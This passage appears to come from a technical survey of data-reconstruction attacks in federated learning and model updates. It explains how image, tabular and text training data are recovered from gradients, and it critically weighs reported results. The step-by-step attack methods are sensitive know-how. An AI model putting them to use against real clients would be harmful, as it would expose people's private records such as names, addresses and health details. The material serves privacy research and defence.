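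The comparison of the two methods used 100 photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). At 20 dB a typical pixel is off by 10 per cent of the brightness range, and every extra 6 dB halves the error. A plain grey square scores about 12 dB on photos like these. On a small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 paper, the older method averaged 46 dB and the newer one 18 dB. On a trained ResNet, the older method scored 7 dB and the newer one 14 dB.

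The older method's use of a different optimiser, L-BFGS, also explains much of its failure. In a separate test on a trained ResNet-18, the full new method scored 20.1 dB. Going back to squared distance lowered the score by 5 dB and going back to L-BFGS lowered it by 15 dB, while removing the smoothness term lowered it by only 0.2 dB.

The larger photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, gave mixed results on a trained 152-layer network. Two pictures of tench were easy to recognise, but almost nothing of a black swan could be recovered. The trained model also made the rebuilt images more typical of their class, so a capercaillie had bluer feathers than in the original photo, and a gecko and a snake each appeared twice. From the averaged gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images, Geiping and colleagues got mostly unrecognisable pictures and a few that clearly showed the object. Local training steps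 did not protect a client with a single image, which could still be recovered from an untrained network after 100 steps.

These two papers are out of date as records of what attackers can do, but later searches still use their loop, and many also use the cosine. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that the search works less well with larger batches, higher resolutions, better-trained models and batches with repeated labels. They attribute the last two effects to similarity between the gradients of different images, which makes it harder to tell which image produced the observed gradient.

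They also proved that the upper bound on the error grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of pixel values. This theorem is weaker evidence than their experiments. The error is a total over every pixel in the batch, so it would grow at that rate even if the accuracy of each pixel stayed the same. The theorem also assumes that the search has a single best solution.

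### Borrowing an image generator

The problem often has more than one solution. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that earlier researchers had found pairs of different inputs that produce exactly the same gradient, even in large networks. An attacker therefore needs another way to choose between candidates, and the smoothness term is a crude one.

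An image generator constrains the search better. It is a network, trained on public pictures, that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, while a generator for such images may take a code of 100 numbers. Searching over codes rules out nearly all the speckled, meaningless images that a search over pixels could reach. But the generator may be unable to produce the client's exact image, so Jeon and colleagues added a second stage that keeps the code found in the first and adjusts the generator's parameters to fit the gradient better.

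They tested this on ImageNet photos shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with batches of 4, an untrained ResNet-18 and a generator trained on ImageNet. The pixel search of Geiping and colleagues scored 13.8 dB, the code search alone 14.3, and both stages together 15.6. The gain is modest, given that the generator was trained on the same collection the targets came from. They also showed that an attacker without suitable pictures can train a generator from gradients collected over many rounds.

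Generators make it harder to judge an attack by eye because they return a convincing picture whether or not it is the right one. Guo and colleagues classify attacks that search only over a generator's codes as recovering the kind of thing in the image, not the image itself. Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026). Its pictures looked coherent and belonged to the right class but scored 11.4 dB, about the same as a grey square.

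Their own attack uses the generator to score how realistic each candidate image is. They train a network to move noisy pictures towards realistic ones. It changes a realistic picture very little, so the size of the change measures how unrealistic a candidate is, and they add this to the objective as a penalty. The search still runs over pixels, so the image remains free to follow the gradient.

Baglin and colleagues assumed a server that follows the protocol and clients that take several local steps. Since such an update combines several gradients, the attack computes the fake image's gradient at a point between the old and new snapshots, and it searches for the best point along with the image. On CIFAR-10, early in training, it reached 20.9 dB, compared with 18.3 for the closest method without a generator. On Tiny-ImageNet the scores were 15.5 and 15.2. The CIFAR-10 result is the fairer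 test because Baglin and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet is a selection of shrunken ImageNet photos, so the generator may have seen some of the targets. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* replaces the single point with several points along a curved path, which gave more faithful images on several measures.

### Vision transformers with low-rank adapters

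Many federated projects now start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original weight matrices stay frozen, and clients train only pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. The update is much smaller, which gives an attacker less data to work with.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tested image attacks on vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA. These models cut an image into patches and add to each patch a list of numbers, the positional embedding, that marks where the patch belongs. LoRA fine-tuning usually freezes the positional embeddings, so the update contains little information about position. Existing attacks produced pictures with jumbled patches, even though the pictures' gradients matched the real ones almost perfectly.

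To strengthen the attack, the server prescribes a model with trainable positional embeddings in every block. Clients then also send gradients for these embeddings, which the attacker can match. Badiya and colleagues call this server honest but curious because it tells clients about the design and doesn't change their training procedure. They argue that developers might adopt the design anyway because it improves accuracy. But Guo and colleagues classify a server that changes the architecture to worsen leakage as malicious, and that label fits this server better.

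The attack assumes that the server knows the labels and has a generator trained on similar images that don't include the client's. Badiya and colleagues used the two-stage method of Jeon and colleagues and measured what the extra embeddings added. With one CIFAR-10 image and one step, the embeddings raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB. SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.34 to 0.79. PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB on 128 × 128 faces and from 9.0 to 20.8 dB on 64 × 64 photos of cars. Shrinking the adapters to rank 16, the smallest size they tried, didn't protect the images, as the embeddings still added more than 10 dB.

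Larger batches protected the client more. Using the embeddings raised the attack's reconstruction quality from 12.1 to 21.0 dB with 4 images, but the gains were small with 16 and 32. When clients held 16 images and took several local steps, the best result was 13.6 dB, only slightly better than a grey square. Guo and colleagues, who also attacked adapters, succeeded on low-resolution images but failed on full-size ImageNet photos. Badiya and colleagues did not test images larger than 128 × 128, so high-resolution images remain harder to rebuild.

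### Peeling a batch apart

Reconstructions found by search get blurrier as the batch grows, because the search has to match one averaged gradient with many images at once. If the first layer is fully connected, the ratio of its weight gradient to its bias gradient can help, since it reveals a mixture of the images. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) constrains the search to candidate images that are consistent with this mixture.

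If a model's first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLUs, an attacker can often skip the search and start from the neurons that fire for only one image. Until recently, attacks of this kind stopped after recovering those images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi continue by subtracting what they have recovered, a procedure they call peeling.

The clinic's two-patient batch shows why this works. One neuron fires for both patients, and its gradient is (−1.2, 0.05, −0.7) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Suppose another neuron fires only for the first patient, which reveals that patient's record, (3, −1, 2). The attacker runs its own copy of the model on this record and finds that it contributed (−1.05, 0.35, −0.7) and −0.35 to the shared neuron's gradient. Subtracting this contribution leaves (−0.15, −0.3, 0) and −0.15. Dividing the weight part by the bias part gives (1, 2, 0),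 the second patient's record. In a large batch, each subtraction can leave more neurons with only one remaining image, and the attacker repeats the process until no such neuron is left.

The attacker needs to know that a candidate is a real image and not a mixture, because a wrong subtraction would corrupt everything after it. The attacker also needs the label to compute the image's contribution. To establish both, it tries each possible label and predicts how the biases of the neurons that produced the candidate should have changed. The prediction matches the actual change for exactly one label if the candidate is a real image, and for none if it is a mixture.

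Luby transform codes, a type of error-correcting code, use the same idea. The sender protects a message by transmitting many combinations, each computed from a random subset of the message's bits. The receiver looks for a combination with only one unknown bit, reads that bit, removes it from the other combinations and repeats. Here the images correspond to the bits and the neurons to the combinations.

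Photos share an average look, so some neurons fire much more often than others. Neurons whose weights line up with that average fire for almost every image, while those whose weights point away from it fire only for unusual ones. This makes it far more likely that some neurons will fire for only one image. If each neuron instead had an independent 50% chance of firing for each image, the chance that a given neuron fired for exactly one image out of 100 would be about 1 in 10²⁸.

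Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested how much training data a passive server, which only reads the gradient, could recover from a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons. Each client sent the gradient of one batch. The table shows the share of each batch that they recovered exactly, including the labels.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
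| CIFAR-100 photos | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| EMNIST handwritten characters | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| HARUS phone-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

According to the paper, earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100 images, even when the server could set the parameters to its advantage. The best earlier passive attack worked on batches of about 65 images with a layer of the same width but failed at 150. If the server can adjust the biases, peeling recovers more than 90 per cent of batches of several hundred images on many of the data sets.

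Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe their passive target as an honestly trained network, but the weights in these tests were standard random starting values that nobody had tampered with or trained, so the results apply to the first round of training. They also ran everything in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than training normally does, and they leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work. The method fails abruptly, with the ImageNet rate falling from 94.7 to 17.5 per cent when the batch doubles from 128 to 256.

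Peeling recovers the least typical images first. From one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 17 in the first pass and 18, 13, 10 and 3 in the next four, then stopped with a total of 61. The images recovered early were mostly those that activated rarely used neurons, and in an ImageNet batch these were darker than the rest and looked unusual. A larger batch therefore protects typical images better than unusual ones.

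### Proving that a recovered record is real

People can often tell a real photo from a mixture of two, but a mixture of two rows in a table can look like an ordinary row. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is one reason tabular data seem less vulnerable. An attacker who recovers 1,000 true records among 400 false ones, and can't tell which are which, has learned much less than the total suggests.

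Their attacker is a malicious server that alters the parameters it sends out but not the architecture. The client trains on its whole dataset and returns one gradient per round. The server gives all the first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron fires for the records on one side of a flat boundary, and these boundaries are parallel. After some rescaling, subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's leaves only the records between their two boundaries.

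In the next round, the server cuts every non-empty slice more finely. It also draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. If a slice holds one record, its gradient is a multiple of that record, so only the gradient's length changes. If it holds several, the mixture changes too. The server then checks whether it can rebuild the old slice's gradient by adding up multiples of the finer slices' gradients. Diana and colleagues proved that if it can, and if the records in the old slice are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), every finer slice holds at most one record.

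The attack was tested on 2,048 records from ACS Income, a collection of American survey data, with a three-layer fully connected network that predicts a person's income. A record counted as recovered if it lay within 10⁻⁹ of the true one. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, certified them in the twelfth and never produced a false record. It also recovers the target value, in this case the income.

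For comparison, they ran the attack from *Cutting Through Privacy*, which also slices the data but can't distinguish a slice holding one record from a slice holding several. It needed 20 rounds, even though they gave it the smallest gap between any two records, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones. With a poor guess at the gap, it never recovered everything, and about 8 per cent of its output stayed false. On house-sale records, which lie closer together, it recovered at most 1,000 true records and produced about 420 false ones, while the newer attack again recovered every record within 11 rounds.

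The attack finishes only if a client takes part in a dozen rounds with the same data. Organisations that join every round would meet that condition, but phones take part too rarely.

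## Experiments that rebuild text from an update

Text is harder to rebuild by gradient matching than images are, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list. The search can improve an image by making pixels slightly brighter or darker, but it can't change a token slightly. An attacker can instead search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and round each result to the nearest token's embedding at the end. However, the search usually stops between token embeddings, and rounding then often gives the wrong word.

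LAMP, an attack from 2022, combined this search with a language model that favoured plausible sentences. *DAGER* reports that in tests on GPT-2, LAMP scored 73 on ROUGE-1 for single short sentences and 9 for batches of eight. ROUGE-1 measures, from 0 to 100, how many words the recovered text shares with the original.

A fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an attacker who can test one token at a time needs at most about 50,000 tests for each position. Trying every possible ten-token text would take about 10⁴⁷ tests, which is infeasible. A guessed sentence is also either right or wrong, and anyone who has the model can check it by computing the exact gradient it would produce and looking for that gradient in the update. This check doesn't work for a blurry reconstruction of an image.

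### Testing one word at a time

*DAGER* (2024) introduced the test that most later text attacks build on. Its attacker is an honest-but-curious server that receives one client's gradient.

A transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all language models, represents each token by a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2. The lists pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes in information from other tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately.

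The first attention layer starts by multiplying each token's list $z_i$ by a weight matrix $W$. By the chain rule, the gradient of this matrix is a sum with one term per token:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_i z_i\,\delta_i^{\top},$$

where $\delta_i$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to what the matrix computed for token $i$. Each term is an outer product, a table in which every column is a multiple of $z_i$. Every column of the whole gradient is therefore a mixture of the embeddings in the client's text, much as the ratio for the clinic's batch was a mixture of two patients.

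The attacker can test each token in the vocabulary without separating the mixture. They check whether the token's embedding lies in the gradient's span, which is the set of all linear combinations of the gradient's columns.

Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 3 and a client's text consists of two tokens, "knee" with the embedding (1, 0, 2) and "pain" with (0, 1, 1). The server receives a gradient with the columns (1, 2, 4), (−1, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 5). In each column, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, so all three columns lie on one plane. The embeddings of "knee" and "pain" lie on it too. The embedding of "shoulder", (2, 1, 1), doesn't, because its third number would have to be 5. The server can rule out "shoulder" without guessing anything else about the text.

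Adding a third token, "tablet", with the embedding (1, 1, 0), which is off the plane, lets the gradient's columns combine into any list of three numbers. Every word in the vocabulary then passes the test. The same happens in real models when the number of tokens in the update reaches the hidden dimension.

Below that limit, *DAGER* proves that every true token passes, provided the lists $\delta_i$ are linearly independent. It also proves that a random list of numbers has zero probability of passing. Embeddings of real words aren't random and computers round their results, so in practice a token passes if its distance from the span is below a small threshold.

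The attacker uses the second block's gradient to recover the order of the tokens. In a model that predicts the next token, the second block's input at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can rebuild each sentence from its start. The attacker takes a possible opening token, adds each possible second token, runs the first block on the pair and applies the same test to the second block's gradient. Repeating this extends the sentence one token at a time. In one GPT-2 batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first block's test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second block's test left only the correct 32.

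The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for *DAGER* on film reviews.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (hidden dimension 768) | LLaMa-2 7B (hidden dimension 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's score drops sharply once the reviews contain more tokens than its hidden dimension can separate. The larger model leaks more because its hidden dimension is larger, but the attack took more than two hours per batch of 128. Local training doesn't prevent the attack. When clients trained GPT-2 on 16 reviews for 20 passes in batches of four, the score was still 96. With ten passes, raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score from 95 to 84.

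Some models, such as BERT, process a whole sentence at once, so the second block's input depends on later words too. The attacker then has to test whole sentences, and the score for eight reviews was only 37.

Low-rank adapters lower the limit, because the text must have fewer tokens than the adapter's rank, which is often much smaller than the hidden dimension. At rank 256, the test still scored 94 to 95. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, note that these small updates also leave more wrong tokens that fit almost as well as the right ones. Their attack searches for embeddings within the gradient's span and penalises changes in directions about which the gradient contains no information. *MineGrad* reports that its attack still works at rank 4, so a small adapter isn't a reliable defence against a server.

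### Measuring the distance from the span

A yes-or-no test can fail if a client adds even a little random noise to its gradient. The noise slightly tilts the plane in the three-number example, so "knee" and "pain" no longer lie exactly on it, and a strict threshold rejects them along with the wrong words.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distance but drops the threshold. The attacker starts with a random embedding, adjusts it step by step to reduce its distance from the gradient's spans in the first 15 layers, and picks the nearest real token only at the end. This resembles the image search, but it matches only the spans of a few layers, which takes much less computation than matching the whole gradient. In a next-token model, the attack recovers one token at a time, trying 500 random starts for each. It also penalizes finding the same opening word twice, because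 otherwise several sentences in a batch tend to start with the same word and then fail together.

Researchers tested a newer attack than *DAGER* on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. With one passage and no noise, the newer attack scored 98.8 on ROUGE-1 and *DAGER* scored 93.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 lowered *DAGER*'s score to 0 and the newer attack's to 97.4. At 0.001, the newer attack still scored 71. A fine-tuned model's accuracy on a quiz hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, so developers could add this much noise without losing much accuracy.

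Larger batches were better protected. With eight passages, the score fell from 92 without noise to 40 with noise of 0.00005 and 19 with noise of 0.001. A score of 19 is probably very weak evidence that the attack recovered the text. On another model, LAMP scored 18.5 for eight passages without noise and 19.1 with it, so an attacker may get that far with common words alone.

The paper's abstract calls these the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. But the experiments add noise without the clipping that a differential privacy guarantee requires, so they show that small amounts of noise can fail to prevent reconstruction and don't refute the guarantee.

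Kalikman and colleagues also found that the older attack scored 0 on 16-bit gradients, while the score of their own fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. *DAGER* had reported scores above 99 with 16-bit versions of LLaMa 3. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so the older test may need careful tuning for each model.

The newer attack also did better on models that read the whole sentence at once, scoring 60 with 16 passages to LAMP's 23. On these models it recovers all the passages together, and it often returned copies of one passage without an extra term that makes the recovered text account for the whole span. A tiny amount of noise removed its lead.

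The attack assumes that the server knows the number of passages and their lengths. It often recovers most of a text but not all of it, and the hidden-dimension limit still applies.

### Recovering other participants' sentences

In the experiments so far, the attacker is a server that holds a single client's gradient. Another participant sees only the pooled update, in which the number of tokens easily exceeds the model's hidden dimension. For example, four clients with 32 texts each, at 16 tokens per text, contribute 2,048 tokens in total, while Pythia-160M has a hidden dimension of 768.

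Shrikanth and colleagues showed that a participant can nevertheless recover whole sentences exactly. Their attacker follows the protocol, saves two consecutive snapshots and subtracts their own contribution from the difference, as in the two-phone courier round, which leaves the average gradient of everyone else. This works only if the server applies the average in a plain gradient step and the attacker knows how many clients took part. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only the result every participant receives.

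In a model with separate tables for reading and predicting, the changed rows of the embedding table show which words the other participants used. Although the list is unordered, an attacker can use it to test whether somebody trained on a particular text. Melis and colleagues did this with health-related reviews, checking whether all of a review's words were on the list. The check never missed a review that was in the batch. With batches of 32, 92 per cent of its positive results were correct, but with batches of 512 only 62 per cent were, because a longer list contains all the words of more texts that nobody trained on.

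To turn the list into sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues use the model's output layer, which has one row of numbers per token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and compares it with every row to predict the next token. Training moves the row of the token that actually came next towards the hidden state and moves the other rows away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model gave them. If $o_v$ is the gradient of the row for token $v$, then

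$$-o_v=\sum_{x:\,y_x=v}\alpha_x h_x-\sum_x \alpha_x\,p(v\mid x)\,h_x,$$

where $x$ runs over all the beginnings of sentences in the update, $h_x$ is the hidden state after $x$, $y_x$ is the token that followed it, $p(v\mid x)$ is the model's probability for $v$, and $\alpha_x$ is the weight of that position in the average. The first sum covers only the places where $v$ really came next.

The attacker has the model, so they can compute the hidden state for any partial sentence. If the hidden state after "the scan showed a" points in nearly the same direction as $-o_v$ for "fracture", then "fracture" is a good candidate for the next word. The second sum adds a similar background to every row, so the attacker removes the directions that the rows have in common before making this comparison.

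The attack uses beam search: it starts from every word on the list, keeps the four best partial sentences for each starting word, extends them with every listed word and repeats. The ranking also slightly favors fluent language. Without the comparison of directions, the attack recovered no sentences exactly. Without the preference for fluency, it recovered 48 of 128 sentences instead of 100.

#### Checking a sentence

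Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one against the update. For every distinct word in the candidate except the last, they compute the gradient $g_v$ that this sentence alone would give to the word's embedding row. They then compare it with the row $r_v$ in the pooled update and calculate the scale that fits best:

$$\beta_v=\frac{\langle g_v,r_v\rangle}{\lVert g_v\rVert^2}.$$

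Suppose the update averages 128 sentences with equal weight. A true sentence should then appear in it at a scale of 1/128, or about 0.008. Any word that occurs in no other sentence gives that scale. A word like "the" occurs in many sentences, so its row is a mixture and doesn't fit. A wrong sentence gives poor fits or scales that differ between words. The attacker accepts a candidate only if at least three words fit with nearly the same scale. One of those words must be near the end, to guard against accepting half a sentence. Rare words have the same role here as the neurons that fire for only one image in the attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi.

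Each word must also pass a second comparison, which relies on a particular model design. In Pythia and GPT-J, the attention layer and the MLP both read the block's input, and the model adds their results. This is the parallel-residual design. The first block's MLP therefore reads only the word itself, without its context, and the attacker can compute the MLP's internal activations $a_v$ for each word on the list. The gradient of its output weights is

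$$G=\sum_v d_v\,a_v^{\top},$$

where $d_v$ adds up, over all the places where $v$ occurs, the derivative of the loss with respect to the block's output. The attacker knows $G$ and every $a_v$, and solves for $d_v$. The same scale must fit this quantity too.

This sum resembles the one behind the span test, but it works for much longer texts because repeated tokens share a term and the MLP's internal width is usually four times the hidden dimension. The solution is unique if the activations of the different tokens are linearly independent. This is possible only if the number of different tokens doesn't exceed the width, regardless of the text's length. The 2,048-token experiment had 921 different tokens, more than the hidden dimension of 768 but well below the width of about 3,000.

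#### Peeling sentences away

The attacker then peels the update, as in the image attack, by multiplying each accepted sentence's gradient by its scale and subtracting the result from the original pooled gradient. Words that two sentences shared may now belong to only one, so more candidates can pass the check.

In a test using Pythia-160M and 128 film-review sentences from four clients, the attack recovered 51 sentences in its first pass and 100 after seven more passes. It accepted no false sentences.

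*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) had already used a similar subtraction for an attack by a server. It generates candidate sentences, chooses the one whose gradient lines up best with the update, subtracts its contribution and chooses again. On batches of 16 long film reviews with GPT-J-6B, the attack scored 76 on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, compared with 32 for *DAGER*. But it chooses the best candidate available even if none is correct. One of its reconstructions ended in "really bad!!!" where the original had "really, really bad!". Shrikanth and colleagues can subtract sentences without adding new errors because they check for a consistent scale.

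### How much the participant recovers

Shrikanth and colleagues tested three models with film reviews, medical papers and emails from the former energy company Enron. They cut most texts to 8 or 16 tokens, so a recovered "sentence" is often only the beginning of one. Their main result is that the attack recovered up to 80.2 per cent of sentences exactly, from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Only one of their set-ups reaches that ratio, GPT-J-6B (hidden dimension 4,096) with 16 clients that each hold 64 texts of 16 tokens. The 80.2 per cent figure probably comes from that set-up, because the attack recovered a larger share of some updates closer to the limit.

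On Pythia-160M, the smallest model, the attack recovered fewer texts as the update grew. From 128 texts of 16 tokens each, it recovered 100 when they were film reviews, 123 when they were emails and 117 when they were medical texts. From 512 texts, it recovered 42, 48 and 76 respectively. The token count of a 512-text update is almost eleven times the model's hidden dimension. With still larger updates, recovery approached zero.

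Recovery depended more on the total number of sentences than on the number of clients contributing them. With 512 short film reviews, recovery was 43 per cent when the researchers reached that total by adding clients and 41 per cent when they did so by enlarging each client's batch. Joining many clients that each have little data therefore protects a participant about as much as joining a few that each have a lot.

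The recovered text can be sensitive. From an update averaged over 128 Enron texts, the attack recovered one person's name and street address, and another person's message about seeing a doctor that morning. Running the attack on an update from 64 texts of 16 tokens each took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

The abstract reports 100 per cent precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts is correct. This held in the reference experiment but not for longer texts. With 32 emails, the attack recovered every text of up to 48 tokens, but only 80 per cent of the accepted texts were correct at 64 tokens and 67 per cent at 96 tokens.

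The comparison with older attacks also makes the new one look better than it is. *DAGER*, *SOMP* and FILM, a 2022 attack, recovered no exact sentences in any set-up, even when there were fewer tokens than the hidden dimension. But the older span test can't recover a text's last token, which the model never takes as input, so a text that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of *SOMP* because they had no official code. Scores that give credit for partial matches are a fairer comparison, and the new attack was ahead on those in almost all set-ups.

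#### Noise, clipping and local steps

Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients reduced recovery from 100 of 128 sentences to none at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. This is weak evidence that a little noise protects text, because the attack accepts a word only if its gradients fit closely and so can fail even when the update still contains most of the information. At the smallest noise level that Kalikman and colleagues tried, the span test also failed, but their more tolerant attack recovered most of a single passage. That attack did much worse with eight passages, and nobody has shown that a tolerant attack would work on 128 sentences at once.

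The attack still recovered 100 sentences after clipping without noise. Clipping multiplies a client's whole gradient by one number, which changes the scale at which its sentences appear in the update. The check still works because it only requires every word in a sentence to have the same scale, and clipping preserves that.

Recovery also stayed the same across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. This is plausible when the learning rate is low and the parameters hardly move between steps. It would be more surprising with large steps, since the attacker computes every gradient at the starting snapshot.

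#### Which models are exposed

The full attack needs the parallel-residual design. GPT-2, Mistral and most other widely used open models run the attention layer first and pass its result to the MLP, so the same word produces different activations in different sentences and the attacker can't solve for $d_v$. On these models, Shrikanth and colleagues used a reduced version of the attack without that comparison. Across all the GPT-2 tests, it accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and it found none in updates with 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short film reviews.

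GPT-2 also uses the same table for reading and predicting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the order of the layers. One small test on Mistral suggests that separate tables don't make up for a missing second check.

The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, in which clients train all the parameters, because it needs the changes to the embedding table, the output layer and the first MLP. Clients that train only low-rank adapters usually leave the embedding table and output layer frozen, so a fellow participant gets neither the list of words nor the clues to their order. The server is still a risk to these clients because it receives each client's adapter updates separately, unless something hides them.

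## Experiments that compare two released versions of a model

The attacks described so far start from one training step, or from the few steps that a client takes in a round. Released versions of a model are usually much further apart. Thousands of steps may separate them, each with a gradient computed at different parameters, or the developer may have retrained the model from scratch. In either case, subtracting one version's parameters from the other's doesn't give a gradient. Many observers also see only the model's answers, not its parameters.

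### An update seen only through the outputs

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) studies an observer who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the probability it gives each class. The observer knows the classifier's architecture and has data of the same kind as the training data. The observer sends the same 100 probe images to the classifier before and after an update. With ten classes, each version returns 1,000 probabilities, and the observer subtracts one list from the other to get 1,000 small changes.

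The attacker has no formula for turning these changes into a training example, so they learn the connection from practice cases. They train their own classifier, called a shadow model, update it with one example and record how its outputs on the probe images change. They repeat this 10,000 times, each time starting from the original shadow model and using a different example. Because they know each example's label, they can then train a small neural network to predict the label from the changes.

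On updates of the real target, this network identified the label with an accuracy of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on Insta-NY and 0.68 on handwritten digits. Insta-NY contains Instagram check-ins, which the classifier uses to predict the category of a New York location. Random guessing would score about 0.1 on the two image datasets and 0.29 on Insta-NY. Each update was a single training step on one example, so the results show that a model's outputs alone can reveal the label used in one step, but not what happens when the versions are far apart.

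To reconstruct the example itself, the attacker first trains an autoencoder on their own images. An autoencoder pairs a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers with one that turns the list back into the image. The attacker then attaches the second network to the attack model and trains the combined model on the practice cases to turn the 1,000 changes into an image. On CIFAR-10 and Insta-NY, the reconstructions had about half the squared error of a random example from the right class.

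A random image from the same class is a weak benchmark, because the class's average image has, in expectation, half the squared error of a random member. Measured by squared error, the attack recovered little beyond the label. On the digits, its error was only 18 per cent below that of a random digit of the same class, which is worse than the class's average image should score. Salem and colleagues point out that the rebuilt digits did resemble the originals in shape and rotation.

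For updates with 100 new examples, they trained an image generator on changes in the model's outputs, produced 20,000 candidates, sorted them into 100 clusters and kept one from each. This time they compared the results with class averages, whose error was 60 per cent higher on CIFAR-10, 14 per cent higher on Insta-NY and 5.5 per cent higher on the digits. For a photo of an aeroplane, the closest candidates were blurry aeroplanes against a blue background. An attacker would learn roughly what sort of pictures the developer had added, but wouldn't know which candidate was close to a real one.

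The attack was also less accurate when the attacker's data differed from the target's. When the attacker's practice cases came from Los Angeles check-ins, label accuracy on Insta-NY fell from 0.97 to 0.89 and reconstruction error rose from 0.68 to 1.1. Salem and colleagues describe their setting as simplified because the developer updates the model with at most 100 examples, all of them new.

### One changed entry in a record

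Developers also retrain models because existing records change. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, changed one entry in one person's record and retrained the model from scratch. The attacker knows the rest of the record, including the label the model should predict, such as whether the person earns more than $90,000. The attacker tries every possible value for the missing entry on both versions and chooses the value for which confidence in the correct label rose most from the old version to the new one. An attacker with only the new version chooses the value that gives the highest confidence.

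The table shows how often each attacker found the new value. The first three rows come from American census records with five possible marital statuses, and the others from loan records with 51 possible states.

| Change in one record | New version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% |
| Divorced to married | 5% | 32% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% |
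| California to Ohio | 0% | 27% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% |

Rare values such as South Dakota, which accounts for 0.2 per cent of the loan records, were much easier to find than common ones such as New York, which accounts for 8 per cent. Part of this difference may arise because the attack still tends to favour certain values even with two versions, as Hui and colleagues note. When 100 borrowers moved from California to New York at once, the success rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent.

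Retraining also adds random differences, since a neural network starts from random parameters. In the census experiments, both versions were trained with the same random seed, which removes those differences. With different seeds, the attack that compares both versions did worse but still beat the attack on one version. The loan model was a logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed.

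Finding out whose record had changed was harder. Hui and colleagues took the records of 1,000 married people from the training data and changed 100 of them to divorced. The attacker's 100 best guesses included 20 of the right people, when random guessing would be expected to find 10. In a larger test, with 2,740 changes among 27,403 married people, the attacker found 35 per cent of the changed records with two versions and 11 per cent with one. But the share of unchanged records that the attacker picked also rose, from 8 to 26 per cent. The second version therefore led the attacker to pick more people, but by these rates about 13 per cent of those picked had really changed status in either case, compared with 10 per cent of the whole group.

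### Phrases that became more likely

For language models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found a way to search for training text without practice cases or any data of the same kind. From the next-token probabilities of both versions, the attacker computes a phrase's differential score, which adds up how much more likely each of its tokens became:

$$DS(t_1\ldots t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p_{\text{new}}(t_i\mid t_1\ldots t_{i-1})-p_{\text{old}}(t_i\mid t_1\ldots t_{i-1})\bigr].$$

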